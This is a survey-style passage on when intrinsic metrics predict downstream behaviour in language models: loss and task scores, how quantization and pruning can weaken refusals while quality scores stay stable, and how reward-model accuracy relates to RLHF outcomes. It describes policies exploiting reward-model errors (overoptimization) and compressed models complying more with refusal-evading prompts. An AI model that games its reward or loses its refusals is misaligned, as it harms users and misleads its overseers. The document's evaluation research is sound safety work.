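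A version of NeuNeu that received only the model's earlier task scores, and no loss, achieved about 90 percent of the reduction in error. Token probabilities supplied the other 10 percent. Adding the average loss to the task scores did not help, so average loss had no incremental validity, in the sense used for ratings of AI agents. The method has so far worked only on classification tasks, and a developer must complete the first fifth of a training run before using it.

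Another approach is to measure loss on many kinds of text. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts task scores from a combination of losses, so that text resembling the task can count for more. An accurate fit required more than 200 validation sets, which suggests that a single average loss omits much of the information needed to predict task scores.

Neither method helps much when small models fail a task completely. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with this case by making the task easier. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens, and vary the amount of help. Small models then begin to succeed, and their scores rise smoothly both with more help and with more training compute. Leaving out the limits for the lowest and highest possible scores, the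 formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))),

where C is the logarithm of training compute and H is the amount of help. The researchers fit the constants on small models with varying amounts of help, then set H to zero to forecast what a large model will do without any.

In one test, Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³. The large model solved 25.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points, while a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three sets of problems, their methods reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. They suggest that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous abilities. They tested only problems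 with definite answers, and their methods need worked solutions or a stronger model to provide the help. The methods also predict the task score directly from compute, without using loss.

### When loss predicts

Average loss is most dependable for comparing models that have the same training data and will do the task without fine-tuning. The developer must also measure loss on the same validation text for every model, and per byte if the models use different tokenizers. A team choosing between two designs for its next model can often meet these conditions, but someone comparing finished models from different companies usually cannot, because the companies use different data and fine-tuning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can shift task scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute.

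To forecast performance on a task, some of the small models must already do better than chance on it, and their losses must cover a wide enough range to show the shape of the curve. The developer also has to check that the task follows a regular curve, since most of the 46 tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined did not.

How a developer lowers the loss can also matter. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on written formulas of molecules and tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV. When they lowered the loss by making the model larger, results on most tasks improved. When they lowered it by training one small model for longer, results after fine-tuning soon stopped improving. With a linear probe, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks, and performance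 peaked before the model had seen all the training data once. The flatness measure proposed by Liu and colleagues did not reliably predict the results either. These models had at most about 200 million parameters and learned from molecules, so the figures may not apply to models trained on ordinary text. But Springer and colleagues found a similar decline in OLMo-1B, so a falling loss late in a very long training run is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model will be better.

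## Quality scores and safety behaviour in compressed models

Developers often compress language models to run on cheaper hardware, and many people use compressed copies made by third parties. Whoever makes the copy usually checks that it predicts text and answers general questions about as well as the original. They often assume without testing that it also refuses the same harmful requests and follows instructions as faithfully.

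### Compression and the usual acceptance test

The most common compression method is quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision. Most models use 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space. Two popular quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose the rounded values. GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, supports precision levels down to about 2 bits.

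Pruning removes whole layers or zeroes the weights that seem to matter least. Low-rank factorization replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thinner ones. For example, replacing a 4,000 by 4,000 table with two 4,000 by 1,000 tables reduces the count from 16 million numbers to 8 million. The usual technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), splits the table into components ordered by size and drops the smallest.

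*Fidelity Is Not Safety* (Kennedy and Kennedy, 2026) describes the usual acceptance test for a compressed copy of a model. The copy's perplexity should be no more than about 1.15 times the original's, so its average loss rises by at most about 0.14 per token. Its accuracy on a general benchmark such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, should match the original's to within the margin of error. Some teams also check that the copy's internal outputs resemble the original's on random inputs.

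### Stable quality with fewer refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested whether stable quality scores justify skipping safety tests. The study covered six open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters: two sizes of Llama 3.2, two of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. Kadadekar tested them at up to seven GGUF precision levels, along with five AWQ and six GPTQ copies at 4 bits. The 51 versions included six baselines.

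Each version answered 735 prompts that tested quality, including summaries, questions and coding tasks. Three metrics measured the replies' similarity to a reference answer (BERTScore, which uses a neural network), shared wording (ROUGE-L) and coherence. Another 468 prompts tested safety, which covered refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias (with BBQ) and resistance to prompts designed to get around refusals.

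Kadadekar called a compressed version a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine of the 45 versions met this definition. Mistral 7B at about 2 bits narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

| Model | Compression | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
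| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, about 3 bits | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies were hidden dangers. GGUF copies at about 4 bits or more did much better, and none of their refusal rates changed by more than 3 points when a language model scored the responses. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of the smaller Qwen2.5 model lost both quality and refusals, so a quality check would have caught them.

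The labels look fairly reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first judge, Gemma 3 12B, on 89.9 percent, and none of the ten versions in the table changed category. No human checked either judge, though. The quality scores are more doubtful. Compression rarely improves a model, so a rise of 8 points in BERTScore probably reflects something else, such as a change in the length or style of the replies. The usual acceptance test relies on perplexity or benchmark accuracy, not BERTScore, so the table alone doesn't show that it would have missed these failures.

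Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign that would be easier to measure, and tested an index of how much the openings and length of a model's refusals had changed. The index flagged all ten versions in the table and put 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group, but Kadadekar had tuned it on the same versions. It also requires refusals to analyse, so a team would already have to send the model harmful requests and could simply count how many it refuses.

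### Pooled and per-model correlations

Kadadekar also calculated, for each model, the correlation between quality and safety across its precision levels. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. BERTScore, for example, correlated positively with refusals in three models and negatively in the other three. A pooled correlation, calculated from all the models' versions together, therefore has the wrong sign for at least one model in every pairing. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data differs from the trends within the groups.

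If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be positive or negative by chance, and all six would have the same sign only once in 32 times (2 × (1/2)⁶). About 35 of the 36 pairings would therefore split between positive and negative anyway. With so few precision levels per model, we cannot tell from the 36 observed splits whether quality and safety are linked in opposite directions in different models or not linked. In either case, a developer could not infer safety from quality.

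Averages across models can hide large changes even in safety scores themselves. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often models refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The pooled rate was 18.6 percent at 16 bits and 19.1 percent at 4 bits, but the rate for one small Qwen2.5 model rose by 22.4 points and the rate for another fell by 15.2 points. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found that a stable overall bias score could also hide opposite shifts for different demographic groups within a single model.

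### Why the direction varies

Earlier studies disagreed about whether quantized models refuse less often. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) offers an explanation based on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

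Two of the three models changed in opposite directions at 4 bits. When a reply had already begun to comply with a harmful request, Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content in 24.2 percent of cases, compared with 18.0 percent for the original model. Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with prompts designed to get around refusals fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent. However, its refusals of harmless requests written in a similar style rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change.

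Loss did not predict these changes. At 4 bits, Llama's loss rose the least of the three models, by 0.038 per token (about a 4 percent increase in perplexity), but its compliance with such prompts changed the most. A different 4-bit format raised Qwen2.5's loss more than any other format did, but left its behaviour unchanged.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. If W stands for the original weights and E for the rounding error, the quantized weights are W + E. Kaya built models with weights

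W + aE,

where a = 1 gives the 4-bit copy, a = 1/2 applies half the error and a = −1 reverses it. The change in behaviour grew almost in proportion to a, by 4.6 points per unit for Qwen2.5 and −7.2 for Llama. Six versions of each model with shuffled or random errors of the same size moved in both directions and averaged close to zero. At half the real error, Llama's loss rose by only 0.005 per token, which a perplexity check would probably miss, but it already complied 5.8 points less often.

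The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between programs even at the same number of bits. A common 4-bit GGUF format did not significantly change Llama or Qwen2.5, in line with Kadadekar's results. But the two studies' GPTQ results conflict. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 20.9 points less often, while Kaya's complied with them 5.2 points less often. The studies used different software and prompts, and either could explain the conflict.

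In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies had almost the same loss as the originals and no significant change in their overall rates, yet the judged outcome changed for 3 to 10 percent of prompts. A few cases of a copy answering prompts that the original refused therefore don't prove that the copy is less safe. In the test on replies that had begun to comply, Qwen2.5's increase was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels, with a margin of error from 6 to 33, but 6.2 points by the automatic judge, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

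### Repairing refusals

If refusals can weaken without a loss of quality, it should also be possible to restore them without a gain in quality. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, did this with Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They measured quality with MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, and safety by the share of harmful requests with which a model complied. These are the results for Llama at the sampling settings where the AWQ copy did worst:

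| Version | Harmful requests complied with | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 25.1% | 6.65 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 42.4% | 6.51 |
| Repaired, mostly low precision | 25.0% | 6.52 |

The two compressed versions were almost equal in quality, but the unrepaired one complied with harmful requests far more often. To make the repaired version, the researchers estimated which weights mattered most for safety, kept those at 16 bits and quantized the rest. This saves less memory than quantizing every weight.

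They also tested three methods that train the model during or after quantization. With harmless training data, Llama's compliance at its default settings rose from 0.3 percent to between 16.9 and 42.3 percent at 4 bits, while MT-Bench stayed between 6.40 and 6.71. Rounding may not be the main cause, because compliance was already between 15.1 and 41.7 percent at 8 bits, and earlier research had found that even slight fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Precision seems to matter more below 4 bits, since compliance at 2 bits was between 36.9 and 82.0 percent.

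For these models, the repair worked in four steps:

1. The original and the quantized model answer the same prompts.
2. The researchers mark the original's answer as the better one in each pair.
3. An importance score identifies the weights that matter most for safety.
4. Further training moves the quantized model towards the preferred answers by changing only those weights.

On Llama quantized with QLoRA, one of the three methods, this reduced compliance from about 42 to 2.4 percent. Training without the restriction on weights gave the same result but took 3.8 hours of GPU time instead of 1.2. The repair needs the original model, or another well-behaved model, to supply the preferred answers.

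### Invented steps in procedures

Compression can also affect how faithfully a model follows instructions. In July 2026, Kennedy and Kennedy tested this with made-up operating procedures, each with ten ordered steps and an eleventh that applied only under certain conditions. They gave each model two procedures and asked it to list the exact steps of one. They counted the steps in the compressed model's answer that did not belong to that procedure and subtracted the original model's count.

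The study compared low-rank model copies made with SVD against pruned copies. The main tests used 24 procedures and 144 queries per version, and the Qwen3 test was smaller.

| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to original | Extra invented steps per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Low-rank, mild | 1.069 | 1.73 |
| Mistral 7B | Low-rank, stronger | 1.201 | 2.93 |
| Mistral 7B | Pruning | 1.176 | −0.15 |
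| Qwen3 8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Low-rank, mild | 1.089 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Low-rank, stronger | 1.290 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pruning | 1.289 | 0.07 |

The mildly compressed low-rank copy of Mistral comfortably passed the perplexity check but added nearly two wrong steps to each answer. The pruned copy had worse perplexity but added no wrong steps. Across all three models, low-rank copies added steps, while pruned copies added almost none. Quantized copies passed at moderate strength, but one failed slightly at a higher strength, adding 0.10 steps per query.

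Only the Mistral results clearly support the claim that the usual checks miss such failures. Kennedy and Kennedy count the Qwen3 copy as passing, but its perplexity ratio of 1.17 is above their own limit of 1.15. Llama began to add steps only when its perplexity was far outside the limit, so the usual check would have rejected it. A model could also score badly by copying steps from the second procedure in the prompt, which is a different fault from making them up. The models listed the steps but did not carry them out, so the effect on a working agent is uncertain.

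Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the failures to errors that are both large and concentrated in a few directions. If ΔW is the difference between a table of original weights and its compressed version, they calculate

error rate = Σ‖ΔW‖² / Σ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights in a table and Σ adds up the tables. A second statistic gives the share of the error that lies in each table's eight largest components. Requiring both to exceed a threshold correctly separated the failing from the passing versions of Mistral and Llama. However, the researchers chose the thresholds using those same six versions. The explanation does fit Kaya's finding that random errors had no consistent effect while real rounding errors of the same size did.

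### Where quality scores did predict losses

Much of what compression damages is predictable, as Wang and Bagci (2026) found in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*. They damaged eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise or removing layers, and the others were GPTQ and two pruning methods. They tested 16 tasks in four answer formats and described the share of ability that remained, after correcting for guessing, as

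c = e^(−nh),

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in that format. If tasks always fail in the same order, their values of n should rank the same way whatever the damage.

Within a model, tasks mostly failed in the same order under compression as under random damage, with a median correlation of 0.875 between the two orders. Tasks failed earlier when the original model had only a narrow preference for the right answer, and models lost facts with rare answers before those with common ones. After measuring four tasks on a compressed model, Wang and Bagci could predict its accuracy on the other twelve to within 0.11 or 0.12, compared with 0.20 or more when they assumed every ability declined equally.

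The answer format also affected n under compression. It was typically 1.4 times as high for writing a bare answer as for choosing from a list, and 6.5 times as high for writing the answer twice in a set layout. At a compression strength that leaves a model 90 percent of its ability to choose from a list, it would keep 86 percent of its ability to write the answer and only 50 percent of its ability to write it twice correctly. Multiple-choice benchmarks, which many acceptance tests use, therefore measure one of the last abilities to fail.

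These results are compatible with the studies of refusals. Wang and Bagci did not measure safety behaviour, and their order did not hold reliably for longer answers such as code and multi-step reasoning. It also did not carry over between models under GPTQ, the method that produced the most hidden dangers in Kadadekar's study. Most of their tests involved much heavier damage than an acceptance test would allow. Damage also normally lowers accuracy, but it can raise or lower a refusal rate.

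von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, measured both sides of the question on 17 compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, including some made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the original. Retained performance had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 with retained truthfulness, ethics and robustness to altered inputs. For safety, which combined refusals, resistance to attempts to get around them and willingness to answer harmless requests, the correlation was −0.04. Fairness and privacy had correlations of 0.36 and 0.33, which were not statistically significant.

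In two compressed versions of Llama, performance and safety changed by very different amounts. A pruned version kept only 40 percent of the original's reasoning score but all of its safety score. The GPTQ version kept 99.9 percent of the original's knowledge score but 84 percent of its safety score. With only 17 versions, a moderate link between performance and safety could have gone undetected. The strong correlations are also partly due to the heavily pruned versions, which did badly on many measures and so widened the range of scores.

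The format of the test may explain some of the difference between truthfulness and refusals. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization of Qwen3 4B lowered multiple-choice scores on general knowledge and on ethics and bias by similar amounts. When the model wrote its own replies, its compliance with requests to deceive rose by 11 points, while its score for following clear instructions fell by only 1 point. But its success on ordinary user requests fell by 8.3 points, so a broader quality test would have given some warning.

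At 4 bits, the smaller Qwen3 1.7B's coding score fell from 41 to 9 percent, and its apparent compliance with harmful requests rose from 57 to 78 percent. But 42 percent of its replies to those requests were too repetitive to be coherent, so some of that compliance may have been gibberish. Evaluators have good reason to reject a compressed model with a poor quality score, whatever its refusal rate, but they cannot infer from a good score that the model still refuses harmful requests as often as it did before compression.

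### Larger models

Larger models generally lose less quality when compressed. Von Rad and colleagues found this for perplexity in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and quantization could still lower small models' mathematics scores by up to 30 percent. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also included models of up to 70 billion parameters, found that quantization preserved knowledge and truthfulness better than pruning did. In Wang and Bagci's tests, abilities failed in the same order at 32 billion parameters.

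None of these studies measured refusals in models larger than about 8 billion parameters. Refusals, like quality, may well change less in larger models, but a small loss of quality does not establish that, since Llama 3.2 3B changed its behaviour when its loss had hardly changed. The exact figures for small models should not be applied to large ones, since even the direction of change differed between small models.

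Kaya recommends comparing each compressed copy with its original on the same prompts, and including an 8-bit copy to show how much answers change by chance. This takes little GPU time for small models. Kadadekar's safety tests on 51 versions took about 35 hours of GPU time to run and 15 to label, or roughly one hour per version.

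## Reward-model accuracy and the models trained with it

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones well largely in a late stage of training. That stage often depends on a reward model, a second model that gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score for quality. People cannot grade the huge number of answers a language model writes during training, so the reward model grades them instead.

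Developers usually judge a reward model by an intrinsic score called ranking accuracy, the share of test questions on which it gives the better answer the higher reward. The downstream score is the quality of the answers the reward model helps select, or of the language model that developers train with it.

### From preferences to rewards

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and have people or another model mark the better one. The usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, converts the rewards r₁ and r₂ of two answers into the probability that the first is better:

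P(first is better) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

Rewards of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 0.73. Training lowers the loss on each pair, which is log(1 + e^(r_worse − r_better)). The loss is 0.31 if the better answer has the reward of 2 and 1.31 if it has the reward of 1.

Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. A reward model that gives a reward of 2 to the better answer and 1 to the worse one gets the same credit as a model that gives them 2 and −5.

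Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest reward. The language model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, it does. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes answers, and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeats with new answers. The aim is to maximise

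average reward − λ × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and λ sets the penalty for moving. The best-known algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization). RLOO and GRPO are cheaper relatives.

### One benchmark, two uses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on one benchmark with performance in both uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, in six areas that include factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, the reward model must give the highest reward to the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25 percent.

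For best-of-N sampling, an early version of the language model Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each prompt in a set drawn from seven other benchmarks, and each reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, a large sample for this field, benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the picks.

Two design choices made a high correlation more likely. The 113 reward models covered a wide range of scores, and the researchers used a fairly weak language model. When they tried stronger ones, more of the 16 answers were correct, so it mattered less which one the reward model picked. The correlation may therefore be lower for a developer whose model is usually right.

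Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same early version of Tulu with PPO. They scored the resulting policies on nine benchmarks, where the model had averaged 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
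| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built from a different model | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, but among the nine decent ones that matched the policy, its scores did not predict which would produce better policies. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8.

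The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Choosing the reward model with the top benchmark score would have produced a policy that scored 54.5, which is 6.2 points below the best available policy at 60.7. The largest possible gain was 6.6 points.

Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance is 0.72 across the 17 reward models. Without the three that have flipped preferences, it falls to −0.72. For the remaining 14, the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results is still 0.65.

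Malik and colleagues attribute the failures to mismatches between the reward models and the policy. The reward models in the last row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, so a fairly small difference in origin was enough to cause failures. The two reward models in the third row started from Tulu but learned from a different collection of prompts. The researchers tested only five mismatched reward models out of 17, and only one policy, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also reported the best checkpoint from several training runs for each reward model, which would hide any decline later in training.

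Four other reward-model benchmarks showed the same pattern. Scores on all five benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.89 or more across the 17 reward models. This is another case where intrinsic scores agree with each other but do not predict the downstream result. Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

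### Earlier comparisons

Two studies from 2024 had already found a weaker link than developers might have hoped. Nobody can look up the true quality of an answer, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs.

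For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the copy delivered:

(J − J₀) / (J* − J₀),

where J₀ is the true reward of the starting policy, J that of the policy optimised with the copy, and J* that of the policy optimised with the truth itself. If the starting policy scores 1, the copy gets it to 2 and the truth would have got it to 3, the ratio is 0.5.

The copies' accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO, but copies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different shares of the improvement. The 90 pairs all come from ten reward models, so they provide much less information than 90 separate experiments would. Random flips are also milder than the systematic errors real reward models make, such as overrating long answers, which a policy can learn to exploit.

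Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used each of nine popular reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the reward model scores a fixed set of answers once and the language model learns from the resulting pairs. To have people judge the results, they put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote, and collected 12,190 votes.

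The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the untrained model's was 1178. Training with four of the nine reward models, including the largest, Nemotron-4-340B, produced no detectable improvement. Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard test, correlated negatively with the ratings. Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the narrow range of scores probably accounts for part of its failure to predict the ratings.

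The researchers' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, did better. Its best measure was plain accuracy at predicting earlier votes on Chatbot Arena, and they report that it had a correlation of 0.77 with the final ratings. But with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of measures and topics, so the best one will look good partly by luck. The votes in the benchmark, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from the same website, and few developers will have such a close match between test and use.

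### Overoptimization

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. With reward models, this problem is called overoptimization. As training continues, the policy learns to produce answers that get high rewards because of the reward model's errors, and true quality stalls or falls while the rewards keep rising.

Wen and colleagues start from the mildest form, in which the reward is true quality plus unrelated noise:

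r = q + z.

Picking the answer with the highest reward then favours answers with high quality and also answers with lucky noise. If σ_q² is the variance of quality and σ_z² that of the noise, an answer whose reward is R points above average can be expected to be better than average by only

R × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_z²).

When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the reward model ranks 75 percent of pairs correctly. More optimisation still improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the reward.

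True quality falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the answers with the highest rewards, and accuracy on ordinary pairs does little to predict this. When Wen and colleagues used one of their ten reward models as the measure of true quality, quality hardly declined no matter how strongly they optimised with the others. When they used a different one as the measure, quality declined with nearly all of the others, although the accuracies were similar.

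The same thing happens in best-of-N sampling when N is large. Frick and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 32 programs written for a coding task. With many of the reward models, the chosen program became less likely to be correct once the number of candidates grew large. Given a correct program and a faulty one, two of the nine reward models scored the faulty one higher more than half the time.

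Reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's errors much more than best-of-N sampling can. If one answer in a million contains a trick that earns an undeservedly high score, sampling 16 candidates per prompt will produce the trick on fewer than two prompts in 100,000. In reinforcement learning, a policy that produces the trick once receives a high reward and becomes more likely to produce it again. This is probably one reason why reward-model accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling better than those of reinforcement learning.

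*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before deciding which answer is better. Their accuracy was almost the same on three benchmarks, at 74.1, 87.9 and 65.2 percent for Qwen3-14B and 74.7, 88.5 and 65.1 percent for RRM-32B. Each then served as the judge in training Qwen3-8B, and rewards rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of mathematics, science, coding and conversation, the trained model's average score kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

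### Accurate rewards with too little contrast

Overoptimization results from wrong rewards, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward model can fail even when it ranks every pair correctly. In their theory, the key factor is reward variance, meaning how widely the rewards differ among the answers the policy is likely to write.

Here is an imaginary prompt with four possible answers and two reward models:

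| Answer | Policy's probability | Reward from model 1 | Reward from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 40% | 0.98 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 40% | 0.96 | 0.1 |
| Gibberish | almost 0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

Model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly. Model 2 puts the poor answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 83 percent. In the simplest mathematical description of training, each update pushes an answer up or down by

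p × (r − r̄),

where p is the answer's probability, r its reward and r̄ the average reward under the current policy. With model 1, the average is 0.976, so the push towards the excellent answer is 0.2 × 0.024 = 0.0048. With model 2, the average is 0.24 and the push is 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.152, which is 32 times as strong. The reward variances are about 0.0002 and 0.15.

Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Multiplying all of model 1's rewards by a constant would strengthen the push, but only by changing the units. Both models in the example already use the full range from −1 to 1, but nearly all of model 1's range separates gibberish from everything else, and the policy rarely writes gibberish.

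Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth, training takes at least ten times as long, other things being equal. They also proved that the best reward model for one policy can train another very slowly, because the two policies produce different answers. That could explain why reward models built from Llama did so badly with Tulu, although nobody has measured the variance in that experiment. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the rewards, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

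To test the theory, the researchers used ArmoRM, a highly rated reward model, as a proxy for true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy answers, written by the policy itself, and off-policy answers, written by other language models. They also constructed an artificial sixth model that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them rewards that were closer together.

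| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed rewards | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, trained with RLOO. With the squeezed rewards, true quality rose much more slowly than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model improved the policy faster than ArmoRM did, even though ArmoRM defined true quality. In longer runs, quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and could then decline, so accuracy matters more the longer training goes on.

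After one pass, the increase in true quality had a rank correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. These values are consistent with a sample of only six reward models, one of which is artificial and has a large influence on the correlations. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five ordinary reward models identically, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer either measure for choosing among such models. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy need not correlate negatively with improvement in other collections of reward models.

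Off-policy accuracy was a worse predictor even among the five ordinary reward models. The one with the highest off-policy accuracy was trained without any on-policy answers, and it improved the policy least after one pass. This is a problem for public benchmarks, because their answers nearly always come from language models other than the one a developer wants to train.

The evidence on this point is mixed. Wen and colleagues built test sets from answers written by the policy itself and compared them with the mixed answers in RewardBench. The rank correlation with PPO results was 0.65 for the policy's own answers and 0.61 for the mixed ones, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-N sampling, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.75, so the policy's own answers predicted results less well. Using the policy's own answers probably didn't help because the ten reward models all learned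 from the same answers and differed only in the number of flipped labels, so none was especially good or bad at judging the policy's own writing, which is the ability Razin and colleagues varied.

High reward variance does not make up for poor accuracy either. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models, which had RewardBench scores between 65.4 and 90.9. The lowest-scoring model had the highest reward variance with every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own rewards, but not the largest rise in true quality. The best reward model depended on the policy and was not always the most accurate one.

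### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy weights every wrongly ordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that some errors slow training, some hardly matter and some speed it up.

The formula for the update to each answer explains why some reward errors are harmless. If the policy almost never writes an answer, that answer's probability p is tiny, and a wrong reward for it has almost no effect. If a bad answer's reward is wrong but still below the average, the update normally still makes that answer less likely, as it should.

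Mediocre answers are more interesting. Suppose the best answer has a true value of 1 and the policy writes it 1 percent of the time. A mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 30 percent. The rest of the probability is spread over many bad answers worth −1. If the rewards equal the true values, the average is −0.44 and the two pushes are

best answer: 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014
mediocre answer: 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372.

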